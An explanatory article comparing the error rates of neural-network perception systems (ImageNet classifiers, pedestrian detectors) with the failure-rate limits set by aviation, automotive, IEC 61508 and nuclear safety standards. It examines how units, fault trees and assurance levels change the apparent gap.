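# Error rates of deep-learning perception compared with the reliability demanded of safety-critical components

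## Error rates, failure rates and the claim of a gap

Deep-learning perception uses neural networks, trained on large sets of examples, to turn sensor data into descriptions of the world. An image classifier names the object in a photograph, a detector finds the pedestrians in a video frame, and a speech recogniser turns sound into text. Engineers want to put such networks into cars and aircraft, where a wrong output can injure someone. The industries that build this equipment already limit how often dangerous malfunctions may happen. For the most serious ones, the limit is between one in a hundred million and one in a billion hours of operation. Perception networks get roughly one input in a hundred to one in ten wrong, even when the inputs resemble their training data. These figures appear to be many powers of ten apart, though the actual gap depends on what each one measures.

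### The claim

Lohn (2020) made the comparison in some detail in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, a paper about certification, the process by which an authority approves equipment for use. Critics had often called AI brittle, meaning that it works well within certain bounds and breaks outside them. Lohn doubted that it works well enough even within those bounds. He argued that image classification and speech recognition, among the field's most celebrated successes, go wrong orders of magnitude more often than critical systems are allowed to.

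On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best classifiers of 2020 had a top-1 accuracy (the percentage of photographs for which the first guess is right) in the upper 80s. Their top-5 accuracy (the percentage for which the right answer is among the first five guesses) was in the upper 90s. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, had word error rates between 3.1% and 12.7% on four sets of read speech. It beat human transcribers on three of the four, but Lohn still judged its performance far below what certifiers expect of software in critical systems.

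Five years later, a committee on safety engineering reached a similar conclusion in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). It compared an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet with a required error rate of one in a billion, and found that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. Elsewhere, the National Academies start from a 5% error rate, which they call excellent by the benchmark's standards, and judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

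The claim is that the learned component alone misses the target by many powers of ten. Neither source claims that a safe system cannot contain a neural network. The committee advises designing systems that meet the target even though the learned component cannot, for instance by adding radar for the moments when the camera fails. Lohn likewise points out that the required levels apply to systems or functions, and that a system can be more reliable than its parts. Neither of the committee's two statements gives a unit for the one in a billion, and this omission causes much of the difficulty with the claim.

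### Errors and failures

An error here is one wrong output of a perception model on one input. A failure is an event in which the system, or one of its functions, does not do what safety requires. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian in one camera frame and detects her in the next, a tenth of a second later. The detector has made an error, but there has been no failure if the car still brakes in time.

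Computer scientists have long distinguished errors from failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and notes that many errors never reach the system's external state. When the output is a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, every estimate is slightly off, so someone has to decide how large an error must be to count as a failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) counts an error as a failure once it is so large that caution requires treating it as one.

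Writers on machine learning often use "error rate" and "failure rate" interchangeably. Lohn, for example, uses "failure rate" for the share of images that a classifier gets wrong. This is a problem only when someone compares the figure with a safety standard, in which "failure" means something else.

### Per hour and per demand

A car's steering is in use the whole time the car is moving, so its reliability is naturally measured by a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. A smoke alarm is rarely needed, so the useful measure is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it stays silent in a fire. Ahrens (2019), in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, found that where alarms were present in reported fires large enough to set them off, they operated in 88% of the fires. The probability of failure was therefore about 12%, slightly too high for even the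 lowest grade in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, which requires less than 10%. The standard uses failures per hour instead when demands come more than once a year, according to the chip maker Analog Devices.

Converting between failures per demand and failures over time requires knowing how often demands occur. An alarm that fails on 12% of demands will fail about once every 400 years in a house that has a fire every 50 years, but about once every eight weeks in a workshop that has a fire every week.

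An ImageNet error rate resembles the smoke alarm's figure. It is the chance of a wrong answer for each image the network receives, not a rate per hour.

A rate of 10⁻² is one in a hundred, or 1%. Each order of magnitude below that divides the rate by ten, so 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion, which corresponds to an accuracy of 99.9999999%, or nine nines. (The National Academies print ten nines in one place, which would be 10⁻¹⁰.) A year has 8,760 hours, so at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour a single machine running without a break would fail about once in 114,000 years. A fleet that logs ten million hours a year would expect one such failure in a century, and such limits make sense for fleets rather than single machines. For comparison, the National Academies quote a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022, which they work out as one fatal accident in about 25,000 years for a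 person who flies every day. That risk is measured per flight rather than per hour.

### Random and systematic failures

Hardware wears out and can fail at an unpredictable time, as a light bulb does. Engineers call this a random failure. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever the triggering input recurs. For example, if the maker of an alarm clock forgot about leap years, every clock of that model will be wrong on the same morning, even a new one.

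The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508, makes the same distinction in its overview of the standard (IEC, 2022). It attributes random failures to hardware degradation, and systematic failures to causes such as wrong specifications, software errors and human error. It also cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, in which the specification was the primary cause of 44% of the failures, and replacing worn parts on time would not have prevented these.

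A trained network belongs with the clock. As Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains, a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so an image that it gets wrong today it will get wrong tomorrow. One might infer that probability has no place here, because nothing in the network is random. Ladkin, in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, rejects that inference for software in general. The program always fails on a given input, but the arrival of that input may well be a matter of chance, and then so is the failure. Pai puts the same thought into a formula, which in simplified notation reads

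P(error) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the chance that x turns up in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. (Pai calls the result a probability of failure, because for this purpose he treats every wrong output as a failure.)

An error rate therefore describes a network together with its surroundings. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians whenever low sun shines into the lens, and makes no other mistakes. On roads where 1% of the images have low sun, its error rate is 1%. On a road that runs due west and carries evening traffic, 5% of the images may have low sun, and the same network would then have an error rate of 5%.

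The figures in the claim are in-distribution, meaning that the test inputs come from the same population as the training data. Developers usually keep a random part of their data out of training and test the network on it afterwards. Lohn instead tested five networks on a thousand ImageNet pictures that he had degraded in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or partly covering them, and at ten strengths. Accuracy fell gradually in many cases and more suddenly in others, and he concluded that the networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests. The National Academies are more cautious, holding that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. On either view, in-distribution figures make a network look more reliable than it is on other kinds of input.

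An error rate is also an average, so a system that errs on 1% of all images may err much more often on images of pedestrians at night. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, told a webinar that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

### Lohn's arithmetic

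Lohn did attach units. A camera that delivers ten images a second delivers 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 an hour. For the target he took the most lenient numerical level in aviation, one failure per 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ per hour. If every wrong image counts as a failure, the share of images that the network may get wrong is

10⁻³ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸

That is one error in 36 million images, or an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The most lenient level for cars is a thousand times stricter.

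He also worked backwards to find how far apart the images would have to be for a 2020 classifier to qualify. The interval was more than ten hours if one counts top-5 errors and more than 100 hours if one counts top-1 errors. These intervals correspond to the same aviation level of one error per 1,000 hours, which a classifier with a 2% error rate would reach by processing one image every 20 hours. To meet the weakest per-hour grade of IEC 61508, 10⁻⁵ per hour, the intervals would have to be a hundred times longer.

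The multiplication is correct, but Lohn assumes without argument that every wrong image is a failure. That is plainly false of ImageNet, where confusing two breeds of dog is an error but endangers nobody. Even on a road, a detector that misses someone in one frame usually has another chance in a later frame.

Lohn also concedes that treating the levels only as tolerable failure rates oversimplifies the standards, since some of them set no numerical rate for software. He allows that one error in a million may be an unfair requirement for a classifier of diverse objects, because ImageNet classifiers already outperformed people, and critical systems have accommodated people as fallible components for a century. He argues, however, that the rules for licensing human operators do not transfer easily to AI, so for now a network has to meet the rules for software. That may be right about certification,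 but it does not establish how dangerous the network would actually be.

### How the gap changes with the unit

Dividing a network's error rate of 1% per image by a target of one failure per billion hours gives ten million if the units are ignored. Comparing the two rates properly requires knowing the number of images per hour, and dividing them directly in effect assumes one image an hour. At ten images a second, the network makes 360 errors an hour, and if each counts as a failure, the ratio is 360 billion. The table adds two cases in which the network has less to do.

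| How often the network's answer counts | Errors, all counted as failures | Target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units ignored | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 10 million |
| Ten images a second | 360 per hour | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 360 billion |
| One image every 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 10,000 |
| One image per demand, on a rarely needed function | 0.01 per demand | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 100 |

The target in the last row is the upper limit of the strictest per-demand grade in IEC 61508. At the weakest grade, which runs from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹, the same network would have no numerical gap. The choice of target matters nearly as much as the unit. Replacing 10⁻⁹ per hour with Lohn's lenient 10⁻³ reduces the ratio from 360 billion to 360,000.

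The same network, with the same 1% error rate, is therefore either adequate or eleven orders of magnitude short, depending on the row. It falls short by a wide margin in every row that uses the one-in-a-billion target, and to that extent Lohn and the National Academies are right. But these ratios don't establish the size of the shortfall. They don't account for the fact that only some errors lead to failures, which makes the true ratio smaller, or that conditions in use differ from the test set, which will usually make it larger.

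A proper comparison therefore takes several steps:

1. Find the failure rate, or the probability of failure on demand, that the standards require of the function in question.
2. Measure the model's error rate on inputs like those it will meet in use.
3. Convert errors per input into failures per hour or per demand.
4. Work out how much testing it would take to show that the result holds.
5. If the component falls short, see how far redundancy, monitors and abstention can make up the difference.
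6. Check the estimate against operating records.
7. Decide whether to accept the component.

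## Finding the failure rate that the standards demand

Safety standards set failure rates for functions, such as braking a car or showing a pilot the aircraft's height, rather than for kinds of technology. The target for a neural network therefore depends on what the network does and what would happen if it went wrong. A network that chose films for a passenger's seat-back screen would face no limit, while one that gave an autopilot the runway's position, with nothing else to check the answer, would face a very strict one.

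### Grading failures in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. Its rule for the equipment of large aircraft deals with failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the whole aircraft and the people in it. Losing every display of height in cloud would be a failure condition, while a broken wire behind one display is only a failure. The rule sorts these conditions by severity and limits each class in words, so that a catastrophic condition, for example, must be "extremely improbable". The numbers stand in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document that describes one accepted way of meeting the rule and has no legal force of its own. It has five classes:

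- A condition with no safety effect, such as the loss of in-flight entertainment, has no limit.
- A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or gives the crew slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan. The limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
- A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's work, and may injure passengers. The limit is 10⁻⁵.
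- A hazardous condition may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, or overload the pilots so badly that nobody can rely on them. The limit is 10⁻⁷.
- A catastrophic condition kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is 10⁻⁹.

The rule's probability terms describe how often a condition should occur across a fleet. A major condition can be no more likely than "remote", which means that it will not happen to every aircraft of a type but may happen several times across many of them. An "extremely improbable" condition should not happen even once in the working lives of all the aircraft of the type.

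A manufacturer calculates the rate for a condition by predicting how many times it will occur over the lives of all those aircraft and dividing by the total hours they will fly. The limits are approximate. The FAA may accept a result up to twice the limit for a major condition, or up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. A catastrophic condition with a calculated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour can therefore pass.

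Lohn took 10⁻³ per hour as his lenient target for an image classifier, but in practice nobody has to prove that figure. The FAA requires no numerical analysis of minor failure conditions because it considers ordinary industry practice good enough. Even for major conditions, a design review and a good service history are often sufficient, and numerical analysis is usual only for hazardous and catastrophic ones.

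Engineers do the grading early in a project, in a functional hazard assessment. For each function, they ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it and what would happen if it worked incorrectly. Incorrect operation can be worse than loss, because pilots will turn to another instrument if a display goes blank but may believe one that shows the wrong height. The engineers may count anything that reduces the effect, such as another system that does the same job or a crew that can notice the problem and react in time. They must also count anything that makes it worse, such as bad weather. The FAA warns them not to use crew action as a substitute for proper design.

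### Targets for two perception functions

The failure of a perception function is not always classed as catastrophic. Pai discusses a camera system that uses a neural network to detect No Entry signs and warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft when they approach one. If the warning fails, the pilots can still look for the sign themselves, as they are supposed to do anyway. Losing the warning therefore counts as minor, and its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour, a million times looser than the limit for a catastrophic failure. Without pilots to look for the signs, the same failure would presumably belong in a more severe class.

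*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a second case, a network that finds the runway for an aircraft that lands itself. Its hazard table rates a wrong reading of pitch (how far the nose points up or down) as catastrophic and failure to detect the runway as only major, with limits per approach of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴ respectively. The network does not work the controls directly, and conventional systems monitor its output and keep it within bounds.

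The figure of 10⁻⁴ per approach seems too high for large aircraft. When a condition matters in only one phase of flight, as with a landing aid, the FAA applies the limit to each flight rather than to each hour. On that reading, the figure is ten times the limit for a major condition. The rule prevents designers from averaging a landing aid's failures over a ten-hour flight, which would make one failure in 10,000 landings look like one in 100,000 hours and appear to meet the limit. Durand and colleagues call their table notional, so the discrepancy does not affect their method, but the figure would be too lenient a target for a large aircraft.

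Designers may multiply the probability of a failure by the probability of the weather or other outside condition that makes it dangerous. The FAA publishes probabilities that they can use without further justification, such as 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind of more than 20 knots during take-off or landing. But the probability should usually be 1 for conditions the aircraft is designed to handle. The FAA's examples include flying on instruments in cloud and landing in very poor visibility. If an aircraft is approved to land in fog, its designers therefore cannot count the rarity of fog when they calculate the risk from a perception function that fails in it.

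### Where the billion comes from

The limit of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority estimated in the 1960s that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. It reasoned that severe accidents caused by Concorde's systems should be rarer than one in ten million flight hours.

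At first that was the limit for all catastrophic conditions together. Checking it meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the authority found impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

*Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade-press article in Vertical, starts from a different figure, a worldwide rate of roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four in ten million. On this account, the limit of one in ten million was a deliberate improvement, whereas on the FAA's account it roughly preserved the existing rate. The FAA's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and names the standard in which the limit first appeared. The later steps are the same in both.

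All the inputs are round numbers, and the figure of a hundred conditions was assumed for convenience. That figure matters because the probabilities of the conditions add up. In a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, a single condition exactly at its limit would cause one catastrophe a century on average, while a hundred such conditions would cause one a year. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions would have one catastrophe in a million hours from its systems alone, which is the rate the British authority started with for all causes.

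The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept its values. It justifies them by their record in service rather than by how they were derived, and says they are not targets for the accident rate. The one-in-a-billion figure is best understood as a working rule for analysing one failure condition at a time. It has worked well alongside other rules, but differing from it by a factor of two or three means little.

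### Dividing the budget with a fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to turn a limit on a failure condition into a reliability requirement for a single component, such as a camera. The tree is a diagram that starts from the condition and leads down to the failures that could produce it. Where any one of several failures would be enough, their probabilities approximately add up, as long as they are small. Where several failures must happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided that the failures are independent.

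Suppose that a catastrophe requires a main system and its backup to fail on the same one-hour flight. If the main system fails on one flight in 1,000 and the backup on one in a million, both fail together on

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

of flights. The main system fails a million times more often than the limit for the catastrophe, and the aircraft still meets that limit. The billion therefore cannot be a target for every component.

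The FAA gives a fuller example, with seven combinations of failures that would each cause a catastrophe on a 2.5-hour flight. Some of the failures are latent, meaning that nobody notices them until someone checks the part, so the probability of a latent failure is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. In one combination, a part has a latent failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and goes 1,000 hours between checks, so the chance that it has already failed is as high as 4 × 10⁻³. A second part has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of failing during the flight. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight for this combination.

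All seven add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just under the limit.

Although its total is acceptable, the design fails two further conditions that the FAA imposes on catastrophes that need only two failures, one of which may stay latent for more than one flight. First, the latent failure must have a probability of no more than one in 1,000, but the part in the combination above has a probability of four in 1,000. Second, once a latent failure has left the aircraft one failure away from disaster, the failures that would complete the disaster must have a combined rate of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. In the example, one latent failure leaves the aircraft exposed to two others with a combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

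The most demanding requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The FAA also treats a set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. If one neural network's wrong output could bring down an aircraft by itself, even an error rate of one in a trillion would not normally make the design acceptable. Adding a second copy of the network would not help if both copies misread the same picture.

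An engineer can also work down the tree from the top, giving each branch a share of the permitted rate and checking that the shares add up to that rate. Pai uses this method to calculate a single network's share of the permitted rate for the No Entry warning. The calculation also requires converting errors per image.

### Road vehicles

Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers start by describing a malfunction in a particular driving situation, not from a figure for deaths per hour. They then give the malfunction three ratings. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that the victim may not survive. Exposure, from E1 to E4, rates how likely the situation is. Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where they can barely avoid it or cannot avoid it at all.

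The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Lohn reproduces the table for all 36 combinations, in which the level depends only on the sum of the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while a lower total gives no ASIL. Only one combination reaches D, and half of the 36 need no ASIL.

Lohn's examples of ASIL D include an airbag that inflates when it should not and some kinds of unwanted steering or braking. Losing a rear-view camera or the brake lights is ASIL B, and losing both rear lights is ASIL A.

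Automatic braking for pedestrians is rated S3 if failing to detect a pedestrian could be fatal, and E4 if the car meets pedestrians on most trips. With an attentive driver who can easily brake instead (C1), the total is 8 and the function is ASIL B. If nobody in the car is watching the road (C3), the total is 10 and it is ASIL D. Lohn expects automation to raise the ratings of many functions in this way. Developers can lower a rating by limiting where the car may drive. A car that stays in dry, sunny places meets snow less often, which lowers the exposure rating for malfunctions that are dangerous only in snow.

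Lohn gives an approximate hourly failure rate for each level: 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D, 10⁻⁷ for C and B, and 10⁻⁶ for A. The ASIL D figure limits random hardware failures, not how often a correctly working computer misreads a scene. A pedestrian detector could run on hardware that easily met 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and still miss one pedestrian in a hundred.

ISO 21448 covers what the industry calls the safety of the intended functionality, which includes cases where a working system misreads a scene. The National Academies describe the standard as addressing risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities, or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. For example, a network can fail to recognise a person carrying a large box even when the camera works perfectly and the network runs exactly as its developers built it. A failure rate for broken parts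 does not apply to this kind of error because no part has broken.

Developers of such a function need an acceptance criterion, a level of risk that they undertake not to exceed. The table of ASILs does not provide it, so it has to come from a judgement about what risk is tolerable. The National Academies consider that judgement difficult because engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to talk to one another, and because the tolerable risk depends on the setting. It may differ for the same aircraft in airline and military service. Once the tolerable risk is set, designers can divide it among the parts of the system, much as aircraft engineers do with a fault tree.

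In an example with invented numbers, a company decides that overlooked pedestrians may cause at most one fatal collision in 100 million hours of driving. It finds that one dangerous oversight in a hundred ends in such a collision, because in the other cases the pedestrian steps back or a second sensor detects them. The camera function may then make at most one dangerous oversight per million hours. Both inputs are open to dispute, and the first is partly a political question. The required rate for the errors that matter most in this comparison is therefore much less settled in road vehicles than the figure of 10⁻⁸ suggests.

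### Functions that are rarely needed

A smoke alarm, a fire detector in an aircraft's hold, and the protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its instruments detect danger are all idle most of the time. How reliable each has to be depends on how often the danger it guards against arises.

The FAA accepts a figure of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a fire in a cargo compartment. Suppose that every undetected fire destroys the aircraft. To keep such losses at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the detector may miss at most

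10⁻⁹ ÷ (3.5 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.03

of all fires, or about one in 35. By this arithmetic a detector that missed 1% of fires would be good enough, although a 1% error rate looks hopeless beside the billion. The FAA does not leave the matter there. Where such protection has no backup, any single failure that removes it should meet the criteria for a major condition, which means a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour. That stops a manufacturer from fitting a flimsy detector merely because fires are rare.

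Nuclear safety uses a similar chain of reasoning, but regulators set rates per year. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, cite a British target that reactor failures capable of killing more than 100 people should happen less than once in ten million years (10⁻⁷ per year). This is about 10⁻¹¹ per hour, nearly a hundred times stricter than aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. The two are not directly comparable, because the nuclear target covers accidents at a whole reactor, while aviation's limit applies to each of perhaps a hundred failure conditions.

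Nor is 10⁻⁷ the target for the protection system. An accident of this kind requires a dangerous disturbance, a failure to shut the reactor down, and the failure of whatever barriers remain, such as emergency cooling and the containment building. In simplified form:

accidents per year = disturbances per year × probability that shutdown fails × probability that the other barriers fail

Suppose a reactor has one such disturbance a year and its protection system fails on one demand in 10,000, the upper limit of the strictest per-demand grade in IEC 61508. The reactor then has an unprotected disturbance once in 10,000 years on average, and the other barriers have to stop all but one in 1,000 of them to reach 10⁻⁷ a year. With one disturbance in ten years, they would have to stop all but one in 100. The reliability required of a protection system therefore depends on how often the plant will need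 it and on what other barriers are in place.

Goldman and Tsotsos also quote two British figures for the risk of death to a worker in a large industrial plant. The maximum tolerable risk is 10⁻³ per year, and the target is 10⁻⁶ per year. Either could be taken for "the required rate", but they differ by a factor of 1,000, so anyone quoting such a figure should check whether it is a limit or a target.

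### The levels side by side

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with one band for failures per hour and another for failures per demand. The table lists these alongside the levels for aircraft and cars. The aircraft limits come from the FAA, and their pairing with development assurance levels comes from Durand and colleagues. The approximate car rates come from Lohn, and the upper limits of the SIL bands come from Goldman and Tsotsos.

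| Upper limit per hour | Aircraft failure condition (development assurance level) | Road vehicles | IEC 61508, continuous use (per hour) | IEC 61508, rarely needed (per demand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic (A) | – | – | – |
| 10⁻⁸ | – | ASIL D | SIL 4: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous (B) | ASIL C and B | SIL 3: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3: 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | – | ASIL A | SIL 2: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2: 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
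| 10⁻⁵ | Major (C) | – | SIL 1: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1: 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻³ | Minor (D) | – | – | – |
| No limit | No safety effect (E) | – | – | – |

Levels in the same row share a number but limit different things. The aircraft figures limit the rate of an effect on the whole aircraft, from any combination of failures, while the ASIL D figure limits the rate of random hardware faults. The last column uses a different unit.

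### Software has no failure rate in these rules

The letters in the aircraft column are development assurance levels, not failure rates. They set how rigorously a team has to work, and the required rigor increases with the severity of a failure's possible effects. The FAA relies on these levels for complex systems because nobody can test every state that such a system might enter. Instead, the team shows that it has looked for and corrected mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product.

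DO-178C, the aviation guideline for software, states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures" (quoted in Lohn). The US military's system-safety standard similarly rules out estimating it from historical data.

Pai explains that in conventional aircraft, engineers pass numerical targets down only to hardware, while software gets an assurance level. A catastrophic failure condition leads to both the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and level A, but neither implies the other. Nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and the rules do not require such proof.

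Ordinary flight software has never had to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which weakens the usual comparison between neural networks and the standards. A defender of neural networks could fairly call it a double standard to hold a network's error rate to that number.

The defence has limits, because developers of conventional software earn their exemption from a numerical target by providing other evidence. Under DO-178C, as Durand and colleagues explain, they trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the results. They can also show that the program contains no code without a purpose. A network may have millions of parameters that come from training data and correspond to no particular requirement, so developers cannot trace it in the same way. If they also could not state how often it errs, they would have no evidence about it at all. Pai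 expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for learned components, which would settle the matter by adding a demand that conventional software does not face. The new rules would apply when deciding whether to accept a component.

Even for hardware, the numbers are only part of the evidence. The FAA notes that data on component failures are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates, and it does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to pilots' mistakes. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

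### Checking common statements of the targets

Published comparisons often quote these targets loosely. Goldman and Tsotsos write that aircraft have a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour and that each key component must stay below 10⁻⁹. But in the British derivation, 10⁻⁷ was the limit for severe accidents caused by systems, not for failures of any kind. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to a single catastrophic failure condition, not to a component, which may fail far more often if other parts can compensate.

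They also state that road vehicles should fail no more than 10⁻⁸ times per driving hour. If that limit covered every kind of failure, a person who drove 300 hours a year would wait more than 300,000 years, on average, for a breakdown. The figure makes sense only as a limit on dangerous hardware faults in the most critical functions.

Later in the same passage, they call an image classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images unusable in a car whose acceptable rate is one failure in 10⁹ images. They use the example to argue, correctly, that performance means nothing until one compares it with a real safety target. But a real target would have a different unit, since none of the levels in the table is a rate per image.

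The National Academies credit IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, with enabling critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The footnote to that sentence evidently cites the wrong source, the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image classifier. For functions in continuous use, the strictest level in IEC 61508, SIL 4, allows up to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and 10⁻⁹ is the bottom of its band. The committee may have had aviation in mind, since it gives fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of a function that needs SIL 4, and 10⁻⁹ would be the right limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft.

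Correcting the figure makes the target ten times looser, a small change compared with a claimed gap of seven or more orders of magnitude. Attributing the figure to software requirements is a more serious mistake, because it implies that conventional software has met a numerical test that neural networks fail. The aviation guideline for software sets no such test.

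## Measuring the error rate of image recognition

To compare a network with these targets, an engineer also needs to know its error rate. Developers measure it by running the network on images they kept out of its training, comparing each answer with the label people gave the image, and dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of images.

### Testing on held-out images

The usual version of ImageNet has a thousand classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which serve as the held-out set. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, introduced a family of classifiers and tested them in the standard way. They set aside 25,000 of the training images to decide when to stop training, and ran the networks on the validation images only after training had finished. Using the validation images to decide when to stop would have selected networks partly for doing well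 on those particular images, and the scores would have been too high.

The same danger exists on a larger scale, because researchers have compared their designs on the same 50,000 images for years. Tan and Le checked for it by submitting answers for another 100,000 images to the ImageNet website. Their largest network, EfficientNet-B7, classified 84.26% of the validation images correctly and 84.33% of the others. In 2019, at least, the validation score was a fair estimate of accuracy on other images from the same source.

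It is still an estimate from a sample. If a network's true error rate is p, the rate measured on n randomly drawn images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For an error rate of 9% measured on 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, so the measured rate is probably within about a quarter of a point of the true rate. Small test sets give much less precise results. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that the standard error on their set of 655 images could be almost two points.

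The size of the test set also limits how small an error rate the test can measure. One wrong answer in 50,000 is an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. On a test of that size, a network that errs once in a million images and one that errs once in a billion would most likely both score 100%.

### Current scores

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, compared ten models on 48,114 ImageNet validation images whose labels they had corrected. EVA-02, a classifier published in 2024, did best, with a top-1 accuracy of 91.4%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that also handles text, scored 77.6%. That gap may overstate the difference in ability, because Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that the scores of such models depend heavily on how the tester presents the images and reads the answers.

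Other results from 2026 are lower. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record of 89.3% for linear probing, in which developers freeze a network trained on other pictures and train only a simple final layer on ImageNet. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a network trained on ImageNet alone. Smaller networks, which need less computing power, score even lower. The two smallest in *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) reach 81.3% and 83.9%.

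*StableTTA* (2026) reports about 96% top-1 accuracy for a method that adapts networks during the test. The same method raises AlexNet, a network from 2012, from 56.5% to 89.3%, which suggests that the scores are not comparable with ordinary ones. Top-5 scores have become less common, but *StableTTA* lists one for ConvNeXt-Large, which gets 84.4% top-1 and 97.0% top-5 without the adaptation.

An easier test is CIFAR-10, in which every picture belongs to one of only ten classes. In 2019, Tan and Le reported 98.9% accuracy for their own network and 99.0% for the best earlier one. Newer networks have probably improved on these scores. An accuracy of 99.0% still means 100 mistakes in 10,000 test pictures, and the task is far simpler than watching a road.

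Pedestrian detection is closer to what a car needs. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score and reports a person if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to report, but produces more false alarms. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) plots this trade-off from one false alarm per thousand images to one per image. Researchers usually summarise such a curve as a log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of false-alarm rates.

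*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) collects results on the 500 validation images of CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes from European cities. For pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, the log-average miss rates range from 8.8% to 11.0%. When less than 65% of the person is visible, the rates range from 46.6% to 53.3%. The detectors date from 2018 to 2021, so better results may be available today.

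| Task | Network | Test set | Error or miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1, corrected labels | EVA-02 (Volkov and colleagues) | 48,114 images | 8.6% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | ConvNeXt-Large (*StableTTA*) | 50,000 images | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | GPipe, 2019 (Tan and Le) | 10,000 images | 1.0% |
| Pedestrians, mostly visible | APD, 2020 (*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*) | 500 images | 8.8% |
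| Pedestrians, heavily hidden | APD, 2020 (same source) | 500 images | 46.6% |

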